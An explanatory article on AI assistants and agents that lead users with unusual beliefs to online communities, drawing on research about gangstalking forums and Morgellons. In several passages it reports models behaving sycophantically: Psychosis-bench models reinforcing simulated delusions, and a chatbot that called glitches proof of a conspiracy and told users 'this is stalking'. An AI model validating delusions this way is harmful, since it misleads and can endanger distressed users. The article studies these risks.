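# AI assistants that search for and connect users to communities built around unusual beliefs

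## What these assistants do, and what counts as a delusion

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity now also search the web, choose among the pages they find and cite some of them. Some can also send a message or join a site, and these are usually called agents. Routing means leading a user to particular sources, people or groups, whether by citing, recommending or acting. Most routing is ordinary, such as pointing a user to a restaurant, a drug leaflet or a running club. Routing is harder to judge when the user holds an unusual belief, one that few people hold and the available evidence does not support. Many such beliefs have an online belief community, a group whose members gather because they share the belief, and an assistant can find it.

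Suppose a user writes that strangers have been following them for months, and asks the assistant to find other people going through the same thing.

### From the message to the group

Assistants often search with different words from the ones the user typed. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results, and may then send more specific queries. In the page's example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and later for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, so the term presumably came from the first results.

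The assistant could handle the message about strangers in the same way. A query such as "support for stalking victims" should return charities and police advice. But a query containing "gangstalking", a word used by people who believe that an organised group is stalking them and who call themselves targeted individuals, risks opening a data void, where few reliable pages exist and the people who coined the term supply most of the results. Lustig, Brookes and Hunt (2021), in *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*, point out that standard English dictionaries do not include the word. If the CCR8 example is a fair guide, the assistant could find the word in its first results and search for it in the second round, even if the user never typed it. Saved memories can also shape the query. OpenAI gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco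 whose request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan ones. A saved note that the user suspects the neighbours could plausibly enter a query the same way, though OpenAI gives no such example.

The next step is retrieval. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how fragile AI search is, describes the usual sequence, in which a search system fetches candidate pages, a second program scores them for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes an answer with citations from the remaining passages. Source selection is the step at which the assistant decides which pages to use and cite. An assistant may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page that has little effect on the answer.

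In the stalking case, the more relevant source is the less credible one. The user asked for people in the same position, and a forum of targeted individuals matches that request almost exactly. A police page on stalking is more credible but contains no fellow sufferers. On a traditional results page, the user would have seen both links and chosen between them. According to *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a single composed answer shifts the job of evaluating sources from the user to the platform.

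The model's answer can open with "many people experience this", which treats the pursuit as a fact, or it can acknowledge the fear and leave the cause open. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can affect this choice. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) trace sycophancy to the stage of training in which people rate the model's replies and developers tune the model on those ratings. Raters prefer answers that match their beliefs, whether or not the answers are correct.

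The user asked for company, so the assistant naturally finishes by naming a group. With an ordinary assistant, the user must still click the link, read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent can take over some or all of this, such as by opening an account, writing the introductory post or messaging a member. According to the help page, ChatGPT can, with permission, enter a person's name and email address on a restaurant booking form, and the person can grant that permission for one booking or for all future ones. Most people don't mind a restaurant having their name, but they may have more reason to worry about giving it to a forum of strangers who are on the lookout for persecutors.

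Routing users to information and routing them to people should therefore be treated separately. A page is the same for every reader, and the reader can close it, whereas members of a group can comfort a newcomer, interpret a recent incident, ask for updates and notice an absence. Leaving the group may also mean losing friends. This contact can help a lonely person, or it can confirm a frightening belief every day. A single link may lead to both information and people. Lustig and colleagues drew their material from a forum that anyone could read without logging in, so an assistant that cites a thread there as a source also shows the user where to find the forum's members.

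### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The manual's glossary has an older definition, in which a delusion is a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that the person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary. Bortolotti (2013) observed in *Delusions in DSM 5* that only the glossary definition requires the belief to be false.

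Philosophers had pressed for that change because someone can hold the delusion that a spouse is unfaithful, or that a neighbour is a terrorist, and happen to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), these beliefs are delusions because they resist counterevidence and the person does not easily give them up when challenged. So whether the user in the example really has a stalker does not settle whether the belief is a delusion. People make ordinary mistakes about who is behind them in the street, and most drop the idea when a better explanation turns up.

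A persecutory delusion is about harm from others. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, includes beliefs that others are attacking, mocking, harassing, cheating or conspiring against the person or someone close to them. *Persecutory delusion*, an entry in Rouen University Hospital's CISMeF catalogue, uses the same wording. A somatic delusion is about how one's own body works or looks, and CISMeF's *Somatic delusion* includes the belief that one has a serious disease. The conviction that insects or fibres are living in the skin is also a somatic delusion if it is fixed in the way a delusion must be.

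Persecutory delusions are much more common than somatic ones. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, reviewed the records of 228 adults in a Los Angeles day programme for psychosis. Of the 201 with delusions, 96 (47.8%) had persecutory ones and 25 (12.4%) had somatic ones. Because these people were already in treatment, and nearly all had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once, the percentages can't be used to estimate how many users of an assistant hold such beliefs.

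### The subculture clause

Under both the DSM glossary and the ICD-11, a belief does not count as a delusion if other members of the person's "culture or subculture" ordinarily accept it. Both give an article of religious faith as the example. Without this exemption, a psychiatrist applying the rest of the definition might have to treat much of ordinary religion as illness. The exemption also protects people whose doctors come from somewhere else and find their beliefs strange.

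But "subculture" has no minimum size or age, and people can form one online around almost any belief. Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006), in *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, pointed out the absurd consequence that a person could "cure" a delusion by finding an online community that shares it. On this reading, an assistant that located the group would have "cured" the user in a few seconds without changing the belief or the fear.

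One way to repair the definition is to emphasize the words "ordinarily accepted". A person who grows up among believers gets the belief from them, whereas a person who goes looking for believers already has it, and finds a group of people who came for the same reason. This distinction seems right for users who arrive convinced, but it works less well for a user who arrives only uneasy, learns the word "gangstalking" along with a ready-made explanation, and leaves convinced. That user got the belief from a group, much as a convert does. The psychologist Max Coltheart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks, more radically, whether a belief held by every member of a community could still be delusional. If so, agreement would not show whether the people who agree are healthy.

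The clause nevertheless remains in use, and *Delusional Disorder*, a clinical reference article by Bourgeois based on the manual's latest revision, includes it. Designers of assistants can at least conclude that a forum with thousands of members is poor evidence that a user's belief is true or that the user is well.

### Conspiracy theories, religion and contested illness

More than half of American adults accept some political conspiracy theory, according to Psychiatric Times (2024), so a definition of delusion that included them all would be useless. The usual way to tell delusions from conspiracy theories is to ask whom the belief is about. In an interview for The Carlat Report's *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, the psychiatrist Joe Pierre discusses a man who acted on a conspiracy theory because he wanted to save children. The man did not think anyone was targeting him, whereas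 patients with paranoid delusions, Pierre says, tend to act to protect themselves. The beliefs also differ in where they come from. The Hospitalist's *Believing in conspiracy theories is not delusional* says delusions often rest on inner experience, while believers in conspiracy theories rely on evidence they find "out there", for instance online, and reinforce one another's views.

These tests work well for beliefs about the moon landings but badly for a user who believes they are being followed. Targeted individuals share a belief that organised groups stalk people, which looks like a conspiracy theory, but each also believes that the stalkers are after them in particular, which looks like a persecutory delusion. Distress doesn't reliably separate the two either. Delusions tend to isolate people and conspiracy theories tend to bring them together, but according to the Stanford entry, some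 delusions help in the short term and some conspiracy beliefs do harm in the long term.

Religious beliefs are exempt partly because of the clause and partly because they are difficult to check. The Johns Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* advises careful consideration before classifying a belief as delusional if its truth cannot be known with reasonable certainty. Some beliefs with religious content can still be diagnosed as delusions. For example, many people expect a messiah, but someone who claims to be the messiah will have a much harder time finding people who agree.

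In a contested illness, patients and doctors disagree about whether a set of symptoms amounts to a disease, or about its cause. The symptoms themselves, such as itching or exhaustion, are usually real. A patient who holds an unproven explanation loosely, as the best one available, and drops it when a test comes back negative does not have a somatic delusion, even if a doctor finds the explanation unlikely. Medicine has sometimes been slow to recognise a disease, and an assistant that responded to every disputed symptom by hinting at a mental health problem would insult many people and misdirect some of them.

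### What an assistant can tell from text

Keshavan writes in *Delusional Disorder*, a reference article for clinicians, that diagnosis is made through psychiatric assessment, but acknowledges that a delusion can be difficult to tell from a mistaken belief when the belief is plausible. Being followed is plausible, for example, because some people have violent former partners and some governments watch their critics.

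Burns and colleagues faced the same problem with their clinical records. Some patients feared that the government was monitoring their political posts, or that apps were accessing other parts of their phones. Such things do happen, so the researchers counted these fears as delusional only because of their context, the distress they caused and how far they centred on the patient. Javaid (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, likewise asks clinicians to distinguish proportionate privacy worries from conspiracy beliefs and from fixed delusions, and thinks they need technical as well as psychiatric knowledge to do so.

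An assistant is in a much worse position to judge. It receives text, sometimes with stored text from earlier conversations. It cannot examine the user, talk to a sister or look out of the window. A delusion is defined by whether the person keeps the belief despite contrary evidence, and a single message shows almost nothing about that. The sentence about strangers could come from a person with psychosis, a person with a stalker, or a novelist. An assistant cannot diagnose any of them, so its response has to be tolerable for all three.

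### The kinds of evidence

Few studies appear to have directly tested AI agents that connect deluded users to communities. Researchers have studied parts of this process separately, using methods suited to rather different questions.

Studies of forums show how members talk to one another. Lustig and colleagues collected 420 threads, about 225,000 words, from the largest gangstalking forum they could find. Another 80 threads were unavailable because their authors had deleted them. The researchers used software to pick out words far more frequent there than in everyday British conversation, then read those words in context. This is good evidence of the arguments and advice a newcomer would meet, but not of which members are ill, how they found the forum, or what became of those who left. Javaid cautions that a separate study of gangstalking videos should not be used to estimate how common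 a disorder is, because the material did not come from people with a clinical diagnosis.

In an audit, researchers put fixed questions to an assistant and record its sources. Nguyen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview twenty routine mental health questions in English, and three of them in six other languages, and logged 15,942 citations in 1,140 answers. Government and commercial health sites each made up 22.6% of the English citations, while social platforms, forums and video together made up 3.0%. These figures are reassuring about questions like "How is PTSD diagnosed?" but are weak evidence about the stalking request, because the questions were neutral and did not ask for fellow sufferers. Where they could, the annotators also worked logged out and in fresh sessions, which keeps the results clean but removes the influence of saved memories. *From Prompt to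 Recommendation* (2026) also cautions that a list of citations does not record everything the assistant read.

Experiments with people can establish causes. Au Yeung and colleagues cite one in which users trusted a system more when it had a voice and referred to itself as "I". But ethics review boards are unlikely to let researchers randomly assign people with persecutory delusions to groups that may confirm those delusions, so the volunteers are mostly ordinary adults, and researchers mostly measure short-term effects.

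The remaining method is to simulate conversations, with researchers supplying the user's side and studying the model's replies. Au Yeung and colleagues report that every model they tested on one such benchmark, Psychosis-bench, reinforced the simulated user's delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only around 40% of the turns that called for one, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Researchers can repeat these tests on each new model without putting patients at risk, and they need to because results for one model may not hold for its successor. But a simulated user has no belief to strengthen or give up, so the tests can't show what a frightened person would do after reading the replies.

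## Forums of people who believe they are being stalked by groups

In the early 2000s, long before AI assistants could introduce them, people with persecutory beliefs found one another through personal websites. Bell and colleagues used the links between such sites to test whether their owners formed a community.

### Ten websites about mind control

The researchers chose ten accounts of mind control, each published independently by a single author, and thirty accounts for comparison: ten about cancer, ten about depression and ten about being stalked. Three psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study read all forty as plain printed text, without titles, and judged whether each writer had delusions. All three found delusions in all ten mind-control accounts. One writer blamed the Dutch government and its network of transmitters, another blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and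 a "telepathic amplifier", and a third blamed neighbours who had been in the military. Seven of the ten mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

The psychiatrists could evidently tell these accounts from accounts of ordinary stalking without meeting the writers, but an account that mentions telepathic amplifiers is much easier to classify than a short message about being followed.

The researchers then followed the hyperlinks from the ten sites and treated the result as a social network. Mind Hacks' *Internet mind control and the diagnosis of delusions*, a summary from the same research group, calls it a "small world" network, in which most members have few direct contacts but a short chain of contacts connects almost any two of them. Such networks have a low average distance between members and a high clustering coefficient, which is the chance that two contacts of the same member are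 also in contact with each other. The average distance in the mind-control network was 1.57 links, compared with 4.53 in a randomly connected network of the same size. Its clustering coefficient was 0.158, compared with 0.010 in the random network and 0.588 in a university karate club that the researchers used for comparison.

Part of the result may come from the sampling, because collecting links outward from ten sites tends to put those ten at the centre. A link may also mean only that one author had read another. The similarities between the accounts are harder to explain this way. Several authors cited the same scientific paper on how people hear pulsed radio waves, and many mentioned MKULTRA, the CIA's real programme of experiments on unwitting people. They disagreed about who was attacking them but had apparently been exchanging explanations.

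Psychiatrists had objected to the subculture clause before, but according to Mind Hacks, nobody until this study had identified an obvious example of a subculture built around a belief that would otherwise count as a delusion. The researchers added that probably not everyone in the community was psychotic, since the ten accounts had been picked for their psychosis-like content and the people who wrote them probably also belonged to a wider group with similar worries and different motives. This makes the clause harder to apply, because a belief that many healthy people hold looks more like an ordinary part of a subculture.

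*They Will Surveil You to Death* (2024) treats gangstalking as a "cultural concept of distress", a way of expressing suffering that makes sense within a particular culture. It compares gangstalking with susto, an illness that people in parts of Latin America attribute to a fright. The paper does not accept that the stalking is real, but it argues that clinicians who have never heard of gangstalking may mistake a widely shared belief for one unique to the patient.

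### What people report

Belief in gangstalking, or stalking by a group, often includes mind control. In 2015 Lorraine Sheridan and David James published the first empirical study of people who reported being stalked by a group. Of the 1,040 self-described stalking victims who had completed an anonymous online questionnaire, 128 (12.3%) said that a group was responsible. Zoschak and Reyes (2024) report in *Gangstalking and Targeted Individuals*, an explainer for an organisation that monitors extremism, that Sheridan and James judged all 128 "highly likely to have been delusional". According to Johnston (2024), in the essay collection *Gangstalking*, they did so because many of the acts described were impossible and the rest would have required an elaborate and very expensive operation for no apparent purpose.

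The figure of 100% calls for some caution, because Sheridan and James had only written answers, could not interview or examine anyone, and relied heavily on whether the story could be true, which is not what makes a belief a delusion. Some complaints about several stalkers are also plausible. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, note that a lone stalker occasionally recruits others, who usually do not realise what they are doing. They also cite a US government survey in which 6.8% of stalking victims reported three or more stalkers and could not single out one as responsible. A woman who writes that her former husband's friends keep turning up outside her office is not describing gangstalking, and an assistant that treated her as a targeted individual could put her in danger.

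The 2015 study also compared the 128 people who reported being stalked by a group with 128 who reported a single stalker. The first group scored higher for depression and post-traumatic symptoms, and the experience had harmed their work and social lives more.

The questionnaire was limited because its categories came from research on single stalkers. For the 2020 study, Sheridan and colleagues therefore collected fifty accounts that people had posted online and drew the categories from the text. They searched Google, followed the first 250 relevant links and kept the first fifty accounts that met their criteria, including a minimum of 250 words and an explicit claim to be a victim. They did not estimate how many of the fifty writers were delusional. They also sorted the written answers of the original 128 survey respondents into the new categories, which allows a comparison between the two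 groups.

| What people reported | 50 accounts posted online | 128 survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Being followed or watched | 94% | 85% |
| Being targeted by noise | 44% | 44% |
| Mind control | 40% | 40% |
| A conspiracy by several agencies | 80% | 32% |
| An official cover-up | 64% | 18% |
| Being part of a global phenomenon | 38% | 6% |
| Seeing past events in a new light | 34% | 16% |
| Finding support from other victims online | 26% | 5% |

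The two groups did not differ significantly in the first three rows, but they did in the other five. People in both groups heard noises and felt watched, but those who had posted online were much more likely to have a theory about who was behind it and how far it extended. Online groups may have supplied the theory, or people with a worked-out theory may be more inclined to publish it. The posted accounts also described more vandalism and physical attacks, which a shared theory explains less obviously.

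### The language of one forum

Lustig and colleagues collected 420 threads from a forum with about 14,000 members. The threads contained 2,749 posts, all from seven weeks in the summer of 2020. The researchers compared these posts with an 11-million-word sample of everyday conversation. To count as a keyword, a word had to appear in at least 2.5% of posts, and the difference from everyday conversation had to be large enough to rule out chance with 99.99% confidence. It also needed a "log ratio" of at least 1.5, a measure of how much more frequent the word was on the forum. The researchers equate 1.5 with 2.25 times as frequent, but on the usual scale, where each whole point is a doubling, it would be about 2.8 times. They also looked at which words tended to occur within five words of the keywords.

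Many of their findings concerned grammar. Members often wrote "the gangstalking", as in "the gangstalking increases", where someone else might have written "I feel more watched than before". This wording presents a feeling as an event that happens whether or not anyone perceives it. Someone who asks why the gangstalking gets worse at night will get answers about the night, and nobody has to discuss whether any gangstalking is happening. Members often used "seem" and "seems" to express doubt about details, such as whether a man was the same one as before, but not about gangstalking itself.

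Members also used the word "and" to link gangstalking to other beliefs. They mentioned "voice to skull" technology, which supposedly transmits speech directly into a person's head, 69 times. Web addresses were also common, with "https" appearing 411 times across 140 posts. A person who came to the forum with one worry could therefore pick up several more, along with links to sites about them. An assistant that opened the forum as a source could follow the same links.

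### How a forum can consolidate a belief

The studies show what a newcomer to these forums would find, but they don't show any particular person becoming convinced. One can still infer how each thing a newcomer finds could make the next more persuasive.

Involvement in these forums starts with a name for the experience, "gangstalking". Johnston recounts how the French psychiatrist Charles Lasègue described the onset of persecutory delusions in 1852. His patients noticed real events, took them to be about themselves, and became anxious and confused until a delusion explained what was happening. A newcomer at the confused stage might have noticed a cough on the bus, a neighbour's light and a car that was there yesterday. "Gangstalking" gives these events a single explanation. Lustig and colleagues suggest that the label may give people some sense of order and control. It also gives them a term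 to search for.

Forum members call the supposed stalkers "perps". They use "street theater" to mean strangers acting out a scene that has a private meaning for the target, and "directed conversation" to mean strangers discussing the target's life within earshot. Using these words marks a person as a member. People who learn them also learn what to look for, and anyone who spends enough time in public will see two strangers having an odd conversation.

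Members of these forums can come to treat ordinary events as evidence. *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube*, by Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, analyses fifty videos that self-described targeted individuals posted as proof. Most of the scenes would mean nothing without the commentary. In one, sped-up footage of a shopping centre slows to normal and a red circle appears around someone pushing a rubbish bin. In another, the maker asks viewers to notice a missing hubcap. A third shows a shopping cart on its side in a park, which the maker interprets in a caption as a dead targeted individual. The makers present the evidence as obvious, but they have to point it out because only people who know the signs can see it.

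Filming can also provoke the hostility it is meant to record. In one video, a man films shoppers in a grocery store and accuses them of gangstalking him. The manager asks why he is filming everyone, then asks him to stop. The man could see this as further harassment, even though the manager considers it a reasonable request. Chatbots can also interpret ordinary events this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes an AI that treated technical glitches and coincidental timing as proof of a conspiracy and told users "this is stalking".

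People can also apply the new explanation to their past. One writer in the 2020 study had been bullied in many different places and had blamed bad luck or personal failings. The writer now believed that the same perpetrators had caused all of it, along with failed relationships and lost opportunities. This belief is frightening, but it may also have been a relief.

Some of the material used to support these beliefs is genuine. In 2015 the city council of Richmond, California, declared the city a safe zone from space-based weapons, and according to Johnston, reports of the decision helped make gangstalking look real. New Statesman (2013) found believers citing a declassified Pentagon report on the effects of non-lethal weapons. An assistant that checked only whether its sources were credible would accept both, since a city council and the Pentagon are credible sources on their own actions.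 The New Statesman article also quotes a blogger who finds it helpful that "the stories told by victims worldwide are remarkably consistent". Bell and colleagues had interpreted such consistency as a sign that the people writing these accounts were reading one another's.

Forum members say the purpose of the campaign is to make its targets look mentally ill so that nobody will believe them. Lustig and colleagues counted "crazy" 110 times, nearly always in connection with this fear. A doctor's diagnosis would challenge most beliefs this elaborate, but members can take it as confirmation and suspect the doctor who gives it. Of the fifty writers in the 2020 study, ten said that medical practitioners were part of the conspiracy, sixteen named the police, and twelve named their own family or friends. Users may also suspect an AI assistant that suggests seeing a psychiatrist.

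Since others do not believe them, members encourage one another to collect proof. On the forum, the words most strongly associated with "evidence" were "collect" and "gather", and one member more or less congratulated another on having the chance to collect it. Videos reach a larger audience, and Zoschak and Reyes found thousands of them, many with tens of thousands of views and likes. Lustig and colleagues noticed that the video makers warmly thanked their viewers and told them to stay hopeful, but swore at the people they were filming. Many makers also said that filming gave them back some power because their supposed stalkers were afraid of exposure. The proof rarely persuades outsiders, so members always have a reason to collect more.

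Members argue with one another. Some tell others that they are insane or need serious help, although on an anonymous forum it is hard to know whether believers or passing sceptics wrote these posts. Other members accept gangstalking in general but find someone's version too extreme. Lustig and colleagues think that rejecting the strangest stories protects the majority, who can feel comparatively sane if someone else is the one who is ill. More promisingly, Zoschak and Reyes found people, some of them former believers, who posted counter-evidence and were usually sympathetic. Some viewers of the videos also urged a video's maker not to "feed into it".

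Being believed also matters to people who use these forums. Thirteen of the fifty writers in the 2020 study said they had found support from other victims online, and one wrote that "realising I am not alone has been of massive help". In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Cameron argued that paranoia tends to develop in people who trust nobody enough to share their difficulties. A forum can give such a person people to talk to, but most of them already share the suspicion and are poorly placed to correct it.

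### Do forums cause the belief?

Stalking Risk Profile's *Great article on 'gang stalking' in the New York Times* reports that Sheridan described these communities as "echo chambers" that amplify paranoia and certainty. In the 2020 paper, Sheridan and colleagues raise the echo chamber only as a possibility, and their data can't support a stronger claim. Their study and those of Lustig and colleagues are cross-sectional. They examine what people wrote without following anyone from before they joined, so they can't establish whether the forums convinced their members or attracted people who were already convinced. None of the fifty writers described the stalking as over, but people who had stopped believing in it would have had little reason to post.

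Some people develop such a belief without a forum. In 1810 John Haslam, of the Bethlem hospital in London, described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling his mind and body with a machine called the "air loom". People can also be in difficulty in the months before they join a group, as *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (2020) found for conspiracy groups.

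Other people may be undecided when they arrive. Screenshot Media retells a 2016 New York Times interview with a man in his early forties who had worried that he was imagining the stalking. Then he found an online community whose members said they were being stalked too. This is one man's recollection, and he might have become convinced anyway, but an AI assistant's introduction to a forum could matter most to people like him.

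By contrast, the one attempt to look at change over time did not find harm. Johnston describes a 2019 conference poster by Xuan and MacDonald, who used word-counting software to compare posts in targeted-individual groups with posts in conspiracy and political groups. The posts in the targeted-individual groups had some similarities to the language of patients with psychosis, but the most abnormal ones did not become more disturbed over time. Johnston takes this to mean that the groups did not make people worse and may have supported them. This conclusion seems too generous, because posts that are already the most abnormal have little room to get worse, people who deteriorate may stop posting, and word counts are a crude measure of how firmly someone believes something.

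Research on group-stalking beliefs is limited. *Gangstalking*, a systematic review by Heringer, Campos and colleagues, searched five databases up to November 2024 and found only nine eligible peer-reviewed studies. Three analysed language, three analysed the content of accounts, and three were case studies. The broader evidence on social media and psychosis is also weak. Another systematic review, *I tweet, therefore I am*, found thirteen papers, all of them case reports.

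The evidence is strongest that forums influence what people believe. Where Matthews described an air loom, people today describe voice-to-skull transmitters, often using the same abbreviation, "V2K". Thousands of people did not come up with that abbreviation independently. It is plausible but unproven that forums also make their members more certain or keep them away from treatment. Testing this would require following newcomers over time and comparing them with similar people who never found a forum.

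Even good research on current members might not apply to people whom an assistant brings in. Zoschak and Reyes say that these communities make little effort to recruit and that outsiders rarely stumble into them, so most newcomers probably went looking, and many must already have known the term these communities use. An assistant could supply that term and a link to a forum in the same reply. People who followed the link might be less convinced than those who found the forum themselves, and joining might do them more harm. None of these studies tested this.

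### Violence and despair

A few believers have killed people. Zoschak and Reyes count at least four mass shootings or other acts of violence by targeted individuals in the United States between 2013 and August 2024, including the 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting, which killed 12 people. Sheridan and colleagues cite research by Christine Sarteschi on four men who believed they were being gangstalked and who together killed 28 people and injured 12.

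The role of online groups in these attacks is uncertain. The director of a support group for targeted individuals said he had exchanged emails with the Navy Yard gunman. That year, another man took hostages in a Louisiana bank and demanded that the authorities remove a listening device from his head. But the social media page and handwritten notes he left apparently had no connection to any such group.

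Violence is also very rare among believers. Zoschak and Reyes say that the vast majority neither act violently nor talk about doing so. Sarteschi started with men who had killed, so her research cannot show how likely a believer is to become violent. That would require knowing how many believers there are. Sheridan and colleagues estimate that about 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries feel at some point that a group is stalking them. The estimate is rough, partly because the figures they give for women (12% of stalking reports, and stalking of 8% of women) multiply to nearly 1%, not 0.66%. But even a small fraction of the estimate would be many thousands of people, compared with a handful of attackers.

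Threatening language is more common than violence. Eight of the fifty writers in the 2020 study expressed hatred or violent tendencies, and one wrote, "I may have to kill them before they kill me". There were another sixteen mentions of a determination to fight back, though some writers meant publicity and organising. Sheridan and colleagues point out that thoughts of killing are a recognised warning sign, and that earlier research has linked the belief that others control one's mind or body to a higher risk of violence. An assistant would have good reason to treat such a statement as urgent, but not the belief alone.

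The writers described harm to themselves much more often. Twenty-one of the fifty reported psychological damage, and seventeen reported loneliness or isolation. One said that death sometimes sounded inviting. According to Lustig and colleagues, some targeted individuals believe that their persecutors are trying to drive them to suicide. A newcomer who is already desperate may pick up this belief on the forum and come to see their despair as something the persecutors intended.

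Johnston writes that several of the gunmen in Sarteschi's study had reported gangstalking to their local police before they became violent, and that the police dismissed the reports.

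## Morgellons: an online community around a skin complaint

Morgellons is the name patients use for a condition in which they itch, feel something crawling on them, have sores that heal badly, and see threads or specks coming out of their skin. Most clinicians regard it as a form of delusional infestation, the delusion that parasites or other small things have invaded one's body. Patients usually take the fibres they find to a doctor, and many come away feeling that the doctor did not believe them. From 2002 they could also turn to a website whose founder believed the fibres were real.

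### A name and a register

In 2001 Mary Leitao was trying to explain a rash on her young son's face. According to Undark's *For a Rare Disorder, Is Language Complicating Care?* (2026), she saw fibres there and refused to believe doctors who said the fibres were unrelated to the rash. She searched the medical literature online and found a seventeenth-century description of an illness called the Morgellons, in which children broke out in "harsh hairs" on their backs. She took the name and set up a website, which became the Morgellons Research Foundation.

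*Morgellons disease, illuminating an undefined illness* (Harvey, Bransfield and colleagues, 2009), which Leitao co-wrote, calls the name a "place holder" and concedes that most present-day patients did not match the historical cases. But the name caught on. Families could register on the site and record their symptoms, and by January 2009 more than 13,000 had done so, from every US state and 15 other countries. The register showed how many people thought the name might apply to them, not how many had a disease.

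The foundation also recruited doctors and researchers. Dermatology Times reported that Leitao had written a paper on the condition with a physician, Raphael Stricker, and a nurse practitioner, Virginia Savely, both members of the foundation's medical advisory board. In a 2006 Oklahoma State University press release, *OSU researcher on trail of mysterious disease*, the pharmacologist Randy Wymore assured people with Morgellons that they were not delusional. Anyone searching for the term could now find a journal article and a university that took the condition seriously.

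A spokesperson for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, quoted in Scientific American's *What is Morgellons Disease?*, said patients, advocacy groups and members of Congress had pressed the agency into studying the condition. The members included Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, according to a news report quoted by the blog Respectful Insolence (2012). At its press briefing, the CDC (2008) said it had received about 1,200 inquiries in roughly a year and had $545,000 for the study. Michele Pearson, who led the study, would not tell reporters whether Morgellons was a disease, but she said the suffering was real.

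### The federal study

An appeal for volunteers can't show how common a condition is, because nobody knows the size of the population they came from. The CDC therefore worked with Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health plan with about 3.2 million members in an area where many people had reported the condition.

In *Clinical, Epidemiologic, Histopathologic and Molecular Features of an Unexplained Dermopathy* (2012), Pearson, Selby and colleagues searched the plan's records from July 2006 to June 2008 for words such as "fiber", "fuzzball" and "delusion", then reviewed the files and telephoned the patients. They counted as a case anyone who reported solid material coming out of the skin together with a lesion or a disturbing sensation. They found 104 cases in the records, or 3.65 per 100,000 members, and another 11 people came forward, for a total of 115. More than three quarters were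 women, and the rate was highest between the ages of 45 and 64. The cases did not cluster in any part of the region.

If that rate held across the United States, roughly 11,000 people would have met the definition, not far from the number of families on the foundation's register. The comparison is crude because the register covered other countries and relied on self-reports, but the website may have reached a large share of its potential audience.

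Forty-one of the 115 had a full medical examination. Of 37 biopsies from sores, 15 showed scratching or long-term irritation and six resembled insect bites or a drug allergy. The most common abnormality was sun damage, which is unsurprising in California. Some sores contained ordinary bacteria, apparently because open skin was infected, but the researchers found no parasites and no mycobacteria, the family that includes the tuberculosis bacterium. A dermatologist collected 23 samples of fibres and other material from the skin of 12 people. One seemed to contain nail polish, but most contained protein, probably from flakes of skin, or cellulose consistent with cotton, some of it dyed.

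Of the participants who completed a survey, 54% rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 17.5% of Californians. Sixty-three per cent scored unusually high for concern about bodily symptoms, and half of those tested had traces of drugs in their hair, including opiates, benzodiazepines and amphetamines. These figures can't show what caused the illness, because the study had no comparison group and measured everything at the same time. Stimulants can cause a crawling sensation on the skin, but a person who has had open sores for three years also has good reason to worry about their body and to take drugs for relief.

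Pearson and colleagues found no common medical condition or infectious source. They could not say whether Morgellons was a new condition or wider recognition of an old one, such as delusional infestation. They suggested that patients might benefit from the treatments recommended for delusional infestation. Others described the result more firmly. The news story quoted by Respectful Insolence said the study had concluded that Morgellons exists only in patients' minds, and Huang, Smith and Feldman (2025), in *Public perception of Morgellons disease*, write that the study "determined a neuropsychiatric etiology", meaning a cause in the brain or mind. An AI assistant that relied on such accounts would overstate the finding. A suspicious user who then opened the original study would see "unexplained" in its title and might trust the assistant less on everything else.

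More than three quarters of participants dated their symptoms to 2002 or later, when posts about Morgellons began to appear online. Mazgaj (2012), in *Morgellons*, asks whether the internet had helped to spread a delusion. The dates are weak evidence that it did, because the study enrolled people with current or recent symptoms, and delusional infestation lasts about three years on average, according to Mindru, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome*. Most people who were ill in 2006–2008 would therefore have fallen ill after 2002 even if Leitao had never built a website.

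### From an itch to a group

Carolyn Kolb, 83, told Undark how she came to think she had Morgellons. Her grandson had lice during a visit. A lice clinic found none on her, but she kept itching, and she remembers that her dermatologist "just kind of blew me off really fast". She began combing cocoon-like structures out of her hair and searched the internet, where she came across a book on Morgellons by Savely. It seemed to describe exactly what she was finding in her brush, which made her "pretty sure" what she had.

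Kolb behaved sensibly at each step, but few people describe an itch in terms of fibres or cocoons, so a search for those words could easily lead to a data void. Visitors who recognised their symptoms in the photographs on the foundation's website could also join the register there. But Kolb later used online search to find Jesse Keller, a dermatologist in Oregon, whose prescriptions relieved her symptoms somewhat and let her sleep through the night.

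Huang and colleagues quote a contributor to Wikipedia's discussion of its Morgellons article who had seen nine doctors, had felt "totally alone", and had learned two weeks earlier that the condition had a name. Mazgaj, summarising a paper in *Psychosomatics*, writes that a label relieves anxiety for a while, and that meeting other sufferers ends a person's isolation and makes the illness seem legitimate. This is plausible, but the *Psychosomatics* paper describes only one patient.

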